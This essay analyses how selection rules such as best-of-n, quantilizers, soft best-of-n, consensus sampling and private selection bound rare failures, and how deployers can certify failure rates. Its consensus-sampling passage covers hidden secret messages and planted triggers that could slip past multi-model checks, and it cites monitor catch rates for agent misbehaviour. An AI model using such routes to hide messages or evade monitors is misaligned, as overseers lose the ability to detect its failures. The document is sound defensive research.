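Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, compared final answers directly and analysed how the errors build up. They model the score of a partial solution as its true value plus a bounded bias and random noise from a bell curve. A step goes wrong when a dead end (a partial solution that can't lead to the right answer) outscores every viable one. Drawing more candidates makes a viable one more likely, but it also gives more dead ends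 a chance to score highly through noise. If the language model rarely writes viable steps, the second effect can outweigh the first.

A search that keeps one candidate can't recover once it loses the last viable solution, so the risk accumulates with each step. If the chance of this is 5% at each of 20 steps, the search fails 64% of the time. Keeping w candidates helps, because at least w dead ends must then outscore every viable solution, but the risk still grows with length. This analysis assumes that the noise in the scores is independent between candidates. Real scorers tend to make the same mistake on similar texts, so several dead ends can outscore every viable solution at once.

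Their experiments used two small models. Every method shown used a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model as its scorer. Beam search kept a quarter of its candidates at each step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500 and on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems.

| Model and candidates | MATH-500, best-of-n | MATH-500, beam search | MATH-500, maximin | AIME, best-of-n | AIME, beam search | AIME, maximin |
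|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

Across 16 comparisons, including those on GSM8K and AIME 2025, beam search did worse than best-of-n in nine, better in five and the same in two. Many of the differences are small, and on AIME one more correct answer across three runs raises the score by 1.1 points.

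Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin, keeps partial solutions that score well but differ from one another, so the beam is less likely to fill with solutions that share one scoring error. When they added strong random noise to the scores on 100 MATH-500 problems, accuracy fell by 12.7% in relative terms for beam search and by 1.4% for maximin. They report average gains of 17% to 35% over beam search, but much of that comes from AIME, where a few more correct answers can nearly double a score. On MATH-500 the gain was 0.6 to 4.4 points. Maximin doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee, because it draws as many continuations as beam search and the bound holds for any way of choosing among them.

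The experiments also show that typical behaviour can be far from the worst case. With 64 candidates, 16 of them kept, and ten steps, the bound allows an outcome to become 17 million times as likely. Yet on AIME 2024, beam search raised Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy only from 3.3% under greedy decoding to 7.8%, even though the scorer was built to find right answers. Vijayavallabh's sevenfold increase in copying was also well below the 64-fold increase the bound allowed. An outcome can reach the full factor only if the scorer favours it at every block. If only one block determines whether a reply fails, and the scorer's other choices don't affect it, 8 draws per block raise the failure rate at most eightfold.

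Neither result is evidence about failures that the scorer consistently overrates. For example, a process reward model that scores confident, detailed steps highly could favour a dangerous procedure at every step.

### A random walk that can step back

Beam search can fail even with a perfect value model, as an example in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows. Take a string of 40 random bits. If the first bit is 1, the reward is always about two in a million. If it is 0, the reward is 1 when the last 20 bits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. Strings that start with 1 have twice the average reward of strings that start with 0, so a search that keeps only the highest value chooses 1 and earns almost no reward. Sampling in proportion to reward earns at least 1/3 on average.

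Their own method, VGB, therefore samples from a chosen target distribution instead of maximizing the score. Each finished reply's target probability is its base probability times a weight, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the weight is 1 for replies that pass a test and 0 for the rest, the target is the distribution that rejection sampling produces. If the weight grows exponentially with reward, the target is the optimum for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

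The value of a partial reply is now the average weight of its completions. If these values were exact, the system could match the target distribution exactly by picking each token with probability proportional to its base probability times the value of the resulting partial reply. Small errors in the values add up over a long reply. Suppose the target distribution is over strings of a's and b's, with both letters equally likely at every position, and the value model overrates every partial string that ends in a by 10%. The system then picks a with probability 52.4% instead of 50%. This is a small change for one token, but over 1,000 tokens it changes the probability of some sets of outputs by about 55 percentage points.

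VGB corrects such errors by sometimes erasing its last step. It treats writing as a walk on the tree of partial replies, where each step goes back or forward to a continuation. The weight of going back is the value of the current text. The weight of each continuation is its base probability times its value. Suppose the current text has a value of 0.5, and its two continuations have base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and values of 0.8 and 0.05. The weights are 0.5 for going back, 0.48 for the first continuation and 0.02 for the second, so when the walk moves, it goes back half of the time. At each turn, the walk stays put with probability 1/2, which ensures that it settles into a stable distribution.

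Overrating a partial reply makes the walk more likely to enter it but also more likely to step back out, and these two effects cancel. In the long run, the walk visits each finished reply in proportion to its base probability times its weight, regardless of errors in the values of unfinished replies.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this works in a reasonable time if the weights of finished replies are exact and the estimated value of every partial reply is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, in either direction. For replies of H steps, the number of moves the walk needs to come within a total variation distance of δ from the target grows roughly as H² × (1 + ε)^4 × ln(1/δ). The walk may stop at an unfinished reply, so the system may have to restart it on the order of H times. Values that are wrong by a factor of two need 16 times as many moves as exact values, but the target stays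 the same.

For a guarantee on failures, this is much better than n^B. Suppose the target is the set of replies that pass a test, and half of the base model's replies pass. The failure rate is then at most 2p + δ. If p and δ are both one in a million, the bound is three in a million for any length of reply. Such a small δ is practical because reducing it from 1% to one in a million only about triples the number of moves.

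The assumption about values is hard to meet, though, because it covers every partial reply, including those the base model almost never writes. A single viable partial reply with an estimated value of zero violates it.

A second theorem needs only a limit on the average error over replies from the target and allows errors in the weights of finished replies, but its conclusion is weaker. Except for replies that make up a fraction δ of the target's probability, VGB produces each reply with at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) times its target probability. This shows that VGB can find good replies, but the theorem can't support a limit on failures because it sets no upper limit on the probability of bad replies.

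Rohatgi and colleagues saved time in their experiments by ending the walk at the first finished reply, a shortcut that neither theorem covers. They still found less distortion than with forward-only sampling in several tests. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, the error in the distribution of lengths was 70 with VGB and 92 with forward-only sampling, while the error in object types was about the same. In another test, the same model had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e", and GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent. VGB generally needed more computation. None of the tests measured rare failures, so a deployer who adopts VGB for its guarantee has to run the walk for the full number of moves and find separate evidence that the value estimates are accurate enough.

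## Choose a rule that limits the shift

Best-of-64 can make a failure 64 times as likely because a draft with the highest score is certain to reach the user. A rule that never gives one draft so large a chance has a lower limit. Suppose the system draws n drafts, and no draft ever has more than a K/n chance of reaching the user, whatever the scores. The drafts contain n × p failures on average, so

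probability of serving a failure ≤ (n × p) × (K/n) = K × p

Best-of-n has K = n, and choosing a draft at random has K = 1. Several rules fix K in advance, so the deployer can draw more drafts without weakening the guarantee.

The cap also limits how much selection can raise the probability of good outputs. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, a cap of K = 10 keeps accuracy at 10% or below even with a perfect scorer, while best-of-64 could reach 47%.

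A cap also cannot correct for a scorer that is wrong about common outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small example in which the base model's average true reward is 0.31. With one flawed score, the true reward rose to 0.67 under unrestricted optimization and then fell to 0.40, while a method with a bounded range of adjustment ended at 0.60. With another score, which was badly wrong about outputs close to the base model's usual ones, the bounded method lowered the true reward to 0.04.

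### Draw fewer drafts

The simplest change is to use a smaller n. Cutting the number of drafts from 64 to 8 lowers the limit from 64 in a million to 8 in a million and saves seven-eighths of the computation. If scores follow a bell curve, best-of-8 keeps about 61% of best-of-64's gain in average score. But on the problem that the base model solves 1% of the time, the highest possible accuracy falls from 47% to 8%.

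The drawback, as Huang and colleagues point out, is that n sets both how widely the system searches and how heavily it relies on the scorer, so the deployer can't adjust one without the other. They prove that this lowers quality even at the best possible n. Suppose a base model gives right answers 2% of the time and the scorer has a typical error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the best n is about 290, and the guaranteed shortfall from a model that always answers correctly is about 0.17. The lowest shortfall that any method could guarantee is about 0.07.

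### Quantilizers

A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the base model's outputs. Jessica Taylor proposed it for software agents, as an alternative to always taking the action with the highest estimated value. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the main result: a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The bound holds because no output's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q. In the running example, q = 10% therefore limits failures to 10 in a million.

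A deployer can limit the shift by drawing 60 drafts and serving one of the top six at random. Each of the six then has a 1/6 chance of being served, ten times the 1/60 chance it would have if all 60 were equally likely, so K = 10. Drawing 600 drafts and serving one of the top 60 at random also gives K = 10. To use less compute, the deployer can estimate the prompt's 90th-percentile score in advance and serve the first new draft that beats it, which takes ten draws on average. If only 8% of drafts beat the estimated score, K rises to 12.5, so the estimate needs a margin for error.

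The cap helps most against rare, extreme errors. In the earlier example of a scoring glitch that affects one draft in 10,000, best-of-100,000 served a glitched draft almost every time. A 10% quantilizer would serve one at most 0.1% of the time, however many drafts it drew.

Taylor also showed that quantilizers depend heavily on the distribution they start from, and MIRI lists repeated games among their weak cases. For a language model, the factor of 1/q compounds over repeated requests, as best-of-n's factor does, reaching (1/q)^m for a particular sequence of m replies.

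### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n drafts and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 the result is a random draft from the base model, and as λ grows the method approaches best-of-n.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces the rule to approximate the distribution with the highest average score for a given KL divergence. If scores run from 0 to 1, the KL divergence from that ideal distribution to the one users receive is at most sinh²(λ/2)/n. With 64 drafts, this bound is 0.02 nats at λ = 2 but 86 nats at λ = 10, which is too loose to be useful. A stronger preference for high scores therefore needs many more drafts to keep the bound small. In an example with three possible outputs, soft best-of-n could come close to the ideal trade-off between score and divergence at every n, while best-of-n fell well short of it until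 n reached about 50.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* bounds the divergence from the base model. If scores range over an interval of length R, then

KL divergence ≤ ln( n / (1 + (n − 1) × e^(−λR)) )

The fraction inside the logarithm is more useful for rare failures than the logarithm. A draft is most likely to be chosen when it has the top score and all the others have the lowest. Multiplying that probability by n gives exactly this fraction, so the fraction is the cap K. For scores from 0 to 1 and λ = 2, K is 6.7 with 64 drafts and never exceeds e^2, or 7.4. At λ = 5, K is 45 with 64 drafts and can grow to 148 with more drafts.

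This cap depends on the range of the scores. If a glitch adds 1,000 points to a score, λR becomes so large that the rule behaves like best-of-n. The deployer should clip the scores or replace them with ranks before applying the rule.

The same work also bounds how far the true reward falls short of that of the best output the base model could give. For best-of-n, the bound depends on the scorer's largest error on any output, however rare. Softening replaces that worst error with an average that gives large errors extra weight, but adds a term of ln(C)/λ, where 1/C is the base model's chance of producing one of the best outputs. If that chance is 1% and λ is 10, the added term is 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Softening therefore improves the bound only when the scorer's worst errors are severe. With a perfect scorer, best-of-n has the better bound.

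An experiment in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* is consistent with this. A language-model judge rated replies selected from a one-billion-parameter model's responses to adversarial prompts. When the weak Beaver reward model did the scoring, quality fell at large n, and softening the selection reduced the loss. The paper recommends softening mainly when the scorer is poor.

### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

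Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose a rule with only one, called Best-of-Poisson. The system draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with the result. Averaging the best-of-n multiplier n × u^(n−1) over the Poisson distribution gives, for an output at rank u,

multiplier = (μu + 1) × e^(μ(u − 1))

Best-of-Poisson raises a draft's probability most at the top of the ranking, by a factor of μ + 1, which is also the average number of drafts. The limit on failures is therefore the same as for best-of-n with the same average computation, and it grows with μ. The advantage of Best-of-Poisson is in its KL divergence, which is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average score when the scores are ranks. Because μ can take any positive value, the deployer can also choose a shift between those of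 one draft and two.

HedgeTune, from the same work, chooses the setting for best-of-n, soft best-of-n or Best-of-Poisson. It uses a sample of outputs with both scores and true quality labels to find the setting at which average true quality stops rising. For soft best-of-n on ranks, the covariance between rank and true quality among served outputs is zero at that point, so favouring higher ranks slightly more would not improve average quality. When a reward model conflicted with true quality throughout, HedgeTune set λ to zero and returned the base model.

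The labels can come from a stronger reward model that is too slow for everyday use, and the calibration happens once. But the method maximizes average quality, and failures can become much more common before that average peaks. Suppose quality equals rank, except that the top 1% of outputs are failures with quality 0. Average quality rises from 0.49 with one draft to a peak of 0.81 at 9 or 10 drafts. By then failures make up about 9% of what users receive, up from 1%. The search also assumes that average quality has a single turning point, which isn't true for every ranking.

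### Chi-squared regularization

Huang and colleagues separate search from restraint by maximizing the average score minus a penalty on chi-squared divergence. The optimal distribution multiplies the base probability of each output by

weight = (score − t)/β if the score is above t, and 0 otherwise

The deployer chooses β, and a larger β limits the shift more. The cutoff t is the value that makes the weights average 1 over the base model's outputs. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.02, the cutoff is 0.8, and the weight rises from 0 at a score of 0.8 to 10 at a score of 1.

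The algorithm draws one batch of drafts to estimate t. It then draws new drafts one at a time and accepts each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight. In the example, accepting a draft takes ten tries on average. If the algorithm rejects n drafts, it draws one more and returns it without testing it.

The cutoff t is never more than β below the lowest possible score, since otherwise every weight would exceed 1. So no weight can exceed 1 + (range of scores)/β. For scores from 0 to 1 and β = 1/9, the cap is 10 for any number of drafts, apart from the error in estimating t. A penalty on KL divergence gives a much higher cap. When the score range is ten times β, the largest weight can be about e^10, or 22,000, compared with 11 under the chi-squared penalty.

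With a well-chosen β, the method's guarantee on average quality is within a constant factor of the best possible. In the earlier example, where the typical error is 0.01 and 2% of the base model's answers are right, its shortfall is about 0.07. But this uses β = 0.0014, which allows a failure to become about 700 times as likely. A deployer who needs to cap that increase at a factor of 10 has to use a much larger β than the one chosen for average quality.

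In the experiments with Phi-3-Mini, the method mostly matched or beat best-of-8,192:

| Test and reward model | Change in accuracy, chi-squared | Change in accuracy, best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, OASST (weakest) | +0.9% | −5.6% |
| GSM8K, ArmoRM (strongest) | +12.4% | +13.1% |
| MMLU, OASST | −0.7% | −5.6% |
| MMLU, ArmoRM | +21.1% | +16.2% |
| MATH, ArmoRM | +26.7% | +21.7% |

MMLU here means the mathematics and chemistry questions of a broad knowledge test. Many of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the chi-squared method because it used its best β, while best-of-n used a fixed, very large n.

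A deployer may know a rule's chi-squared divergence but not its largest weight. The earlier chi-squared inequality, rearranged, still gives a limit:

failure rate after selection ≤ p + √(chi-squared × p(1 − p))

Wachi and colleagues apply it to drafts that pass a safety filter, where p is the share of those drafts that are unsafe. Their rule, constrained pessimistic sampling, clips the scores, computes chi-squared weights among the drafts that pass, and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. The rule's chi-squared divergence is at most the range of the clipped scores divided by β, so the limit doesn't grow with n.

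When failures are rare, the cap on the weights gives a much tighter bound than the inequality. For p = one in a million and a clipped range of 9β, the inequality gives 3,000 in a million, while the cap gives 10 in a million. The cap holds exactly for this rule, even with few drafts, because the rule computes the weights from the same drafts it chooses among.

Restraint can also make the system less safe than plain best-of-n. In the earlier test with Llama Guard and Skywork, best-of-256 lowered the share of unsafe replies from 9.1% to 6.8%, but the restrained rule lowered it only to 8.7%, because it relied less on a ranking that tended to favour safe replies. With Beaver, which often favoured unsafe replies, the restrained rule stayed closer to the starting rate than best-of-n did. Neither rule can remove the unsafe replies that the filter let through.

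### Caution

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that a penalty on the whole distribution is too conservative because it holds back every unusual reply equally, including excellent ones that the scorer has judged correctly. The Skywork result supports their objection, but in Huang and colleagues' experiments the penalty did little harm with a good scorer and sometimes helped.

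Their alternative lowers the scores of unfamiliar replies. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations at one layer, using ordinary replies from the base model. The network predicts well on similar replies and badly on unfamiliar ones. The system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each reply's score and serves the reply with the highest result. Training the small network requires prompts but no quality labels.

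They tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B with OASST as the reward model, after training the small network only on GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of right answers with 512 drafts:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty clearly reduced the damage. But on the last two tests, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most familiar reply, so part of the gain may come from relying less on a weak reward model. The prediction target also mattered. On GSM8K, predicting a random network's outputs, the usual target in earlier work on novelty, gave at most 74.9% with 512 drafts.

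Caution doesn't change the bound on failures. The system still serves the top draft of n, ranked by a new score, so the limit in the running example stays at 64 in a million. The penalty lowers the actual failure rate only if failures look unfamiliar to the small network, and a fluent reply that leaks a password might look ordinary. The deployer can plot failures by rank under the corrected score, as for any other scorer.

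### Consensus sampling

The rules so far start from one certified model. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) starts from several models. The deployer believes that some number s of them are safe but doesn't know which ones. The paper addresses failures that nobody can find by reading the output, such as a secret message hidden in ordinary text.

In each round, the system picks one of k models at random and draws a reply from it. It then computes the probability that every model gives that reply, and accepts the reply with probability

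(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

After R rounds without an acceptance, it abstains. A reply that only one model would be likely to write almost never passes.

The chance of drawing and accepting a given reply in one round is the average of its s smallest probabilities. That is never more than its average probability under the s safest models. Adding up R rounds gives

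probability of serving a failure ≤ R × (average failure probability of the s safest models)

If two of three models fail at most once in a million and R is 10, the limit is 10 in a million, even if the third model always fails. The guarantee covers every possible set of failures, so nobody has to define failures in advance.

The drawback is that the system sometimes abstains. It does so with probability (1 − Z)^R, where R is the number of rounds and Z is the overlap, meaning the sum over all replies of the average of the s smallest probabilities. With Z = 0.3 and ten rounds, it abstains 3% of the time, but with Z = 0.01 it abstains 90% of the time. Lowering that to 5% would take about 300 rounds and raise the limit to 300 in a million. Vyas and colleagues' experiments suggest that even harmless language models can overlap very little, which Kalai and colleagues call a crucial limitation.

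Failures that the models share can also pass consensus sampling. An attacker would have to plant a hidden trigger in more than k − s of the models, but some prompts that defeat safety training work on many models at once. A single response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of hidden information, or about 3.5 bits for R = 10, and leaks add up over repeated requests. Consensus sampling is not designed to pick the best reply, and it may discard an unusually good one because only one model would have written it.

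### Private selection

A system is differentially private at level ε if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. The n-fold bound can't protect this guarantee, because selection changes both the distribution with that person's data and the one without it, and can make them differ more.

Suppose a system writes replies from private records, and reply B is e^0.1 times as likely when a certain person's record is present. If the scorer ranks B last, best-of-64 serves it only when all 64 drafts are B. That is e^6.4, or about 600, times as likely with the record as without it, so serving B would be strong evidence that the record is present. Liu and Talwar (2018), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, show that best-of-n can in general increase the privacy loss from ε to nε.

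They fix this by stopping at random. After each draft, the system stops with probability γ and serves the best draft so far. If p is the base probability of an output, p₀ the probability of a higher score and p₁ = p₀ + p, then the output reaches the user with probability

γp / ( (p₀(1 − γ) + γ) × (p₁(1 − γ) + γ) )

One person's data changes each of p, p₀ and p₁ by a factor of at most e^ε. The whole expression therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(3ε), no matter how small γ is or how many drafts the system draws on average. If B has probability 0.5 with the record present and γ is 1/64, the ratio for B falls from about 600 to 1.2.

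If the deployer knows in advance what score is good enough, the system can instead keep sampling until a draft reaches that score. The guarantee then weakens from ε to 2ε, because the probability of an accepted output is its base probability divided by the acceptance rate, and each can change by a factor of up to e^ε. Liu and Talwar prove that no general method can avoid this factor of two.

Random stopping sometimes ends the search too early. With 64 drafts on average, it fails to serve a draft from the top 10% about 12% of the time, compared with 0.1% for best-of-64. The privacy proof also assumes that outsiders see only the final reply, so a deployer should hide the response time, which could reveal the number of drafts. The bound on failures still depends on the expected number of drafts, and here it is 64 in a million.

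A deployer needs this method only when the system reads private data again for each draft. If the model was trained with differential privacy, drawing and ranking any number of its outputs adds no privacy loss, provided that the scorer has not used the private data either.

### Choosing among the rules

Five of the rules can share a cap of 10, which makes them easier to compare. The table assumes that scores are ranks, that each output has a very small probability, and that the rules with a separate cap draw many drafts. Win rates are based on the scorer's own ranking.

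| Rule with K = 10 | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 95.0% | 2.30 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.02 | 93.3% | 1.80 |
| Best-of-10 | 90.9% | 1.40 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 9 | 90.1% | 1.32 |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 10 | 90.0% | 1.30 |

The quantilizer has the highest KL divergence of the five rules, but all five can make failures up to ten times as likely. The quantilizer gives the largest gain because it makes every sample in the top tenth ten times as likely, while the others reach that factor only at the very top. For the same reason, more kinds of scoring error can bring it to its limit. For example, failures at rank 0.91 become ten times as likely under the quantilizer and 4.3 times as likely under best-of-10.

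The settings below show what each rule guarantees in the running example.

| Rule | Limit per million requests | Does the limit grow with more drafts? | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 8 | Yes | Rare right answers that eight drafts miss |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 10 | No | Failures throughout the top tenth |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 2, scores 0 to 1 | 7.4 | Levels off | Scores with no fixed range |
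| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 9 | 10 | Yes, with μ | A scorer that favours failures |
| Chi-squared, β = 1/9, scores 0 to 1 | 10 | No | Failures that a filter has admitted |
| Caution, 64 drafts | 64 | Yes | Failures that look familiar |
| Consensus, R = 10, s models certified | 10 | Yes, with R | Failures the models share, or low overlap |
| Random stopping, γ = 1/64 | 64 | Yes, but the privacy cost stays at 3ε | A scorer that favours failures |

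A deployer who has promised a failure rate and can't be sure the scorer is reliable should use a quantilizer, or a small n if computation is limited. If the main worry is falling average quality, soft best-of-n or the chi-squared rule is a better fit, and HedgeTune can set the strength where quality labels exist. Caution suits a scorer that fails on unusual replies, and the deployer can combine it with any of the caps by ranking on the corrected score.

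If tests show that the scorer ranks failures low, plain best-of-n may be both safer and more accurate than a restrained rule, as it was with Skywork. Plain best-of-n is also better when right answers are rare and the scorer identifies them. Consensus sampling suits deployers who don't trust any single model but have several independent ones with substantial overlap. Random stopping is for systems that consult private records for every draft.

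In the running example, a 10% quantilizer would need 30 million clean draws from the base model to support a limit of one in a million for users, compared with 192 million for best-of-64.

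## Test the system that users receive

Every limit so far starts from a failure rate measured on single draws. A deployer can also run the whole system and count failures among the outputs it serves. For best-of-64, the two approaches need the same number of draws but different amounts of labelling, and they support different claims.

### Two ways to certify one in 10,000

Suppose the deployer wants to show, at 95% confidence, that best-of-64 fails on at most one request in 10,000. By the rule of 3, a direct test needs 30,000 served outputs with no failures. The system makes 64 draws for each output, or 1.92 million in total.

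The deployer can instead audit the base model. Selection can make failures at most 64 times as common, so the deployer has to show that a single draw fails at most once in 640,000. That takes 3 × 640,000 draws with no failures, which is again 1.92 million. Vijayavallabh proposes this audit for copied text, where a looser limit of 1% takes 19,200 failure-free draws for best-of-64 and 2,400 for best-of-8.

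The direct test needs a score for every draw but labels for only the 30,000 winners. The audit needs 1.92 million labels but no scores. At one minute per label, people would spend 500 hours labelling for the direct test and 32,000 hours for the audit, so a large audit usually depends on an automated labeller.

The direct test is also more likely to pass a safe system. If the base model fails once in a million draws, the audit has only a 15% chance of finding no failures. The direct test has a 97% chance of passing the system if the scorer neither favours nor avoids failures, and that chance falls to 15% only if the scorer ranks every failure at the top.

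The audit's result stays valid for longer than the direct test's because it covers every scorer, including any built later. Its limit also tightens as n falls, so the same 1.92 million clean draws limit best-of-8 to 12.5 failures per million requests. The direct test covers one scorer at one value of n, and its result doesn't carry over even to a smaller n. Failures close to rank 0.90 are about 46 times as common under best-of-8 as under best-of-64, so a deployer who cuts n to save money could make the system less safe.

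The deployer can start with the direct test and add the audit later. It generates 30,000 groups of 64 draws, saves them all and labels the winners first. If the winners are clean, the system passes with its current scorer. Labelling the other draws can then extend the result to other scorers.

Keeping the groups together also helps when the guarantee covers a mix of prompts. The 64 draws in a group share a prompt, so the 1.92 million draws are not independent, and the rule of 3 doesn't apply to them. It does apply to the 30,000 groups if the deployer samples their prompts independently from the mix. If no group contains a failure, then by that rule a new group contains one with probability at most one in 10,000. A scorer can pick a failure only from a group that contains one, so the same bound holds for the selected output, whichever scorer is used.

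A test that allows no failures rejects many good systems. If a system's true failure rate among served outputs is one in 100,000, a test of 30,000 outputs would reject it 26% of the time. The deployer can instead test 47,500 served outputs and allow one failure. This supports the same limit on the failure rate and rejects that system only 8% of the time, but it needs 58% more outputs. The deployer has to choose the plan before seeing any results.

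### Other selection rules and labelling errors

The number of outputs a direct test needs depends on how many the system draws per request. The number an audit needs depends on K, the largest factor by which the rule can raise the probability of a failure. For best-of-n, K equals the number of outputs drawn per request, but for other rules the two can differ greatly. The table shows how many full-length outputs each test needs to support a limit of one in 10,000.

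| Selection rule | Direct test | Audit of the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 | 1.92 million | 1.92 million |
| Random choice from the top 6 of 60 | 1.8 million | 300,000 |
| Best of 8 at each of 20 blocks | 240,000 | 3.5 × 10^22 |

A quantilizer takes less work to audit because the deployer never has to run the selection. For step-by-step search, only the direct test is feasible. Vijayavallabh reaches a similar conclusion about defences that limit KL divergence, since no feasible sample would be large enough to audit a budget of 100 nats or more.

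Both tests assume that the labeller catches every failure. If it catches only a share r, a clean sample of N outputs supports a limit of 3/(r × N), not 3/N. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), an automated monitor caught 97.6% of clear cases of serious misbehaviour by coding agents, but gave only 69% of borderline cases the same severity rating. If r is 69%, 30,000 clean outputs support a limit of one in 6,900. The share may be lower still for served outputs, because a failure that one model scored highly may also look acceptable to a similar model. The deployer should therefore estimate r on failures that the scorer ranked highly.

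### Reuse labelled draws for many values of n

A deployer who has not settled on n doesn't need a separate test for each candidate. Given N base draws on one prompt, each with a score and a label, the weighting method that Nakano and colleagues used for WebGPT estimates the failure rate for every n up to N. With the draws sorted from lowest to highest score, the draw in position i has weight

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

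where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all groups of n in which that draw ranks highest. Adding up the weights of the failures gives the estimate.

Suppose 101 of 10,000 draws are failures. A hundred of them rank near 0.90, and the other is the second-highest draw.

| Draws per request (n) | Estimated failure rate | Part due to the second-highest draw | Served outputs that would give similar precision |
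|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 2% | 2,340 |
| 64 | 0.72% | 88% | 310 |
| 512 | 4.9% | 100% | 39 |

The estimate for n = 8 is reliable because it is based on a hundred failures. For n = 64 and above, the estimates depend almost entirely on one draw. If the base model produces an output like that once in 10,000 draws, another sample of the same size would contain none 37% of the time. The estimates would then fall to 0.09% for n = 64 and almost zero for n = 512. Resampling the same 10,000 draws to get an error range wouldn't reveal this problem, because it can't produce a kind of failure that the sample lacks.

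The top draw has the largest weight, n/N, so mislabeling it changes the estimate by that amount. The estimate is therefore useful only for failure rates well above n/N, which is 0.64% for best-of-64 with 10,000 draws. If the sample contains no failures, the estimate is zero, but the upper limit it supports on the failure rate is still 3n/N, or 1.9%. Reusing draws thus reduces the number of draws needed to compare values of n, but not the number needed to certify any one of them.

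After choosing n from such a curve, the deployer should certify the system with that n on fresh draws. Certifying ten values of n on the same draws, at 95% confidence overall, would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/N to 5.3/N when N draws contain no failures.

OpenAI reuses attempts in a related way. For GPT-5.5, it ran 16 attempts at each of a set of hacking challenges and reported pass@12, which measures whether at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. The usual calculation averages over every group of 12 that can be drawn from the 16 attempts, so a challenge solved only once would count as 75% solved.

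### Calibrate the whole pipeline

Some systems show users several answers that passed a filter. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) calibrates both the sampling and the filtering in such a system on questions with known answers. It aims for a final set that contains at least one acceptable answer with a stated probability.

The first stage sets the number of samples. For each possible number, the method counts the calibration questions with no acceptable sample and computes a Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the rate of such questions. It then picks the smallest number whose limit is at most a chosen risk α. With 1,000 calibration questions, 95% confidence and α = 5%, at most 38 questions may lack an acceptable sample. If the limit exceeds α even at the largest allowed number of samples, the system abstains.

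The second stage sets the filter, using only the questions that have an acceptable sample. The filter removes answers that the model gave a low probability, measured by the sum of the negative logarithms of the token probabilities. Its threshold is the strictest one that keeps a second risk, β, within its limit. If 962 questions remain and β is 10%, the filter may remove every acceptable answer on at most 95 of them.

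The combined risk is at most α + β − αβ, which is 14.5% here. At these settings on TriviaQA, five models had average miss rates between 12.5% and 13.8%. Some individual runs probably exceeded 14.5%, given the reported spread of about 1.5 percentage points or more. The technique behind the second stage controls the miss rate on average over calibration sets, so one unlucky set can give a higher miss rate.

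SAFER's guarantee covers only the number of missed questions. A set with one right answer and one dangerous answer counts as a success, so SAFER can't support a claim about rare failures. A deployer can calibrate the complete pipeline as SAFER does, but has to count every failed served output as a miss.

A deployer who searches for the smallest number of samples to use in best-of-n would also need to correct for every value tried, because the failure rate can rise as well as fall as n grows. Wang and colleagues can try many values on the same questions without this correction because extra samples never remove an acceptable answer, so the miss rate never rises.

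### What developers publish

OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use parallel computation. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI called the thinking model's safety results "strong proxies" for the Pro version's and did not repeat the safety evaluations on Pro. It did test Pro on biology, because parallel computation can raise scores and the thinking model was already close to OpenAI's "High" risk threshold.

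The GPT-5.5 card from April 2026 continues this approach. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model with parallel computation, and evaluates Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. All the separate results the card names for Pro come from capability tests. OpenAI skipped Pro on the hacking challenges because the ordinary model had saturated them. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of the card, Zvi Mowshowitz considers this selective testing fine in most cases.

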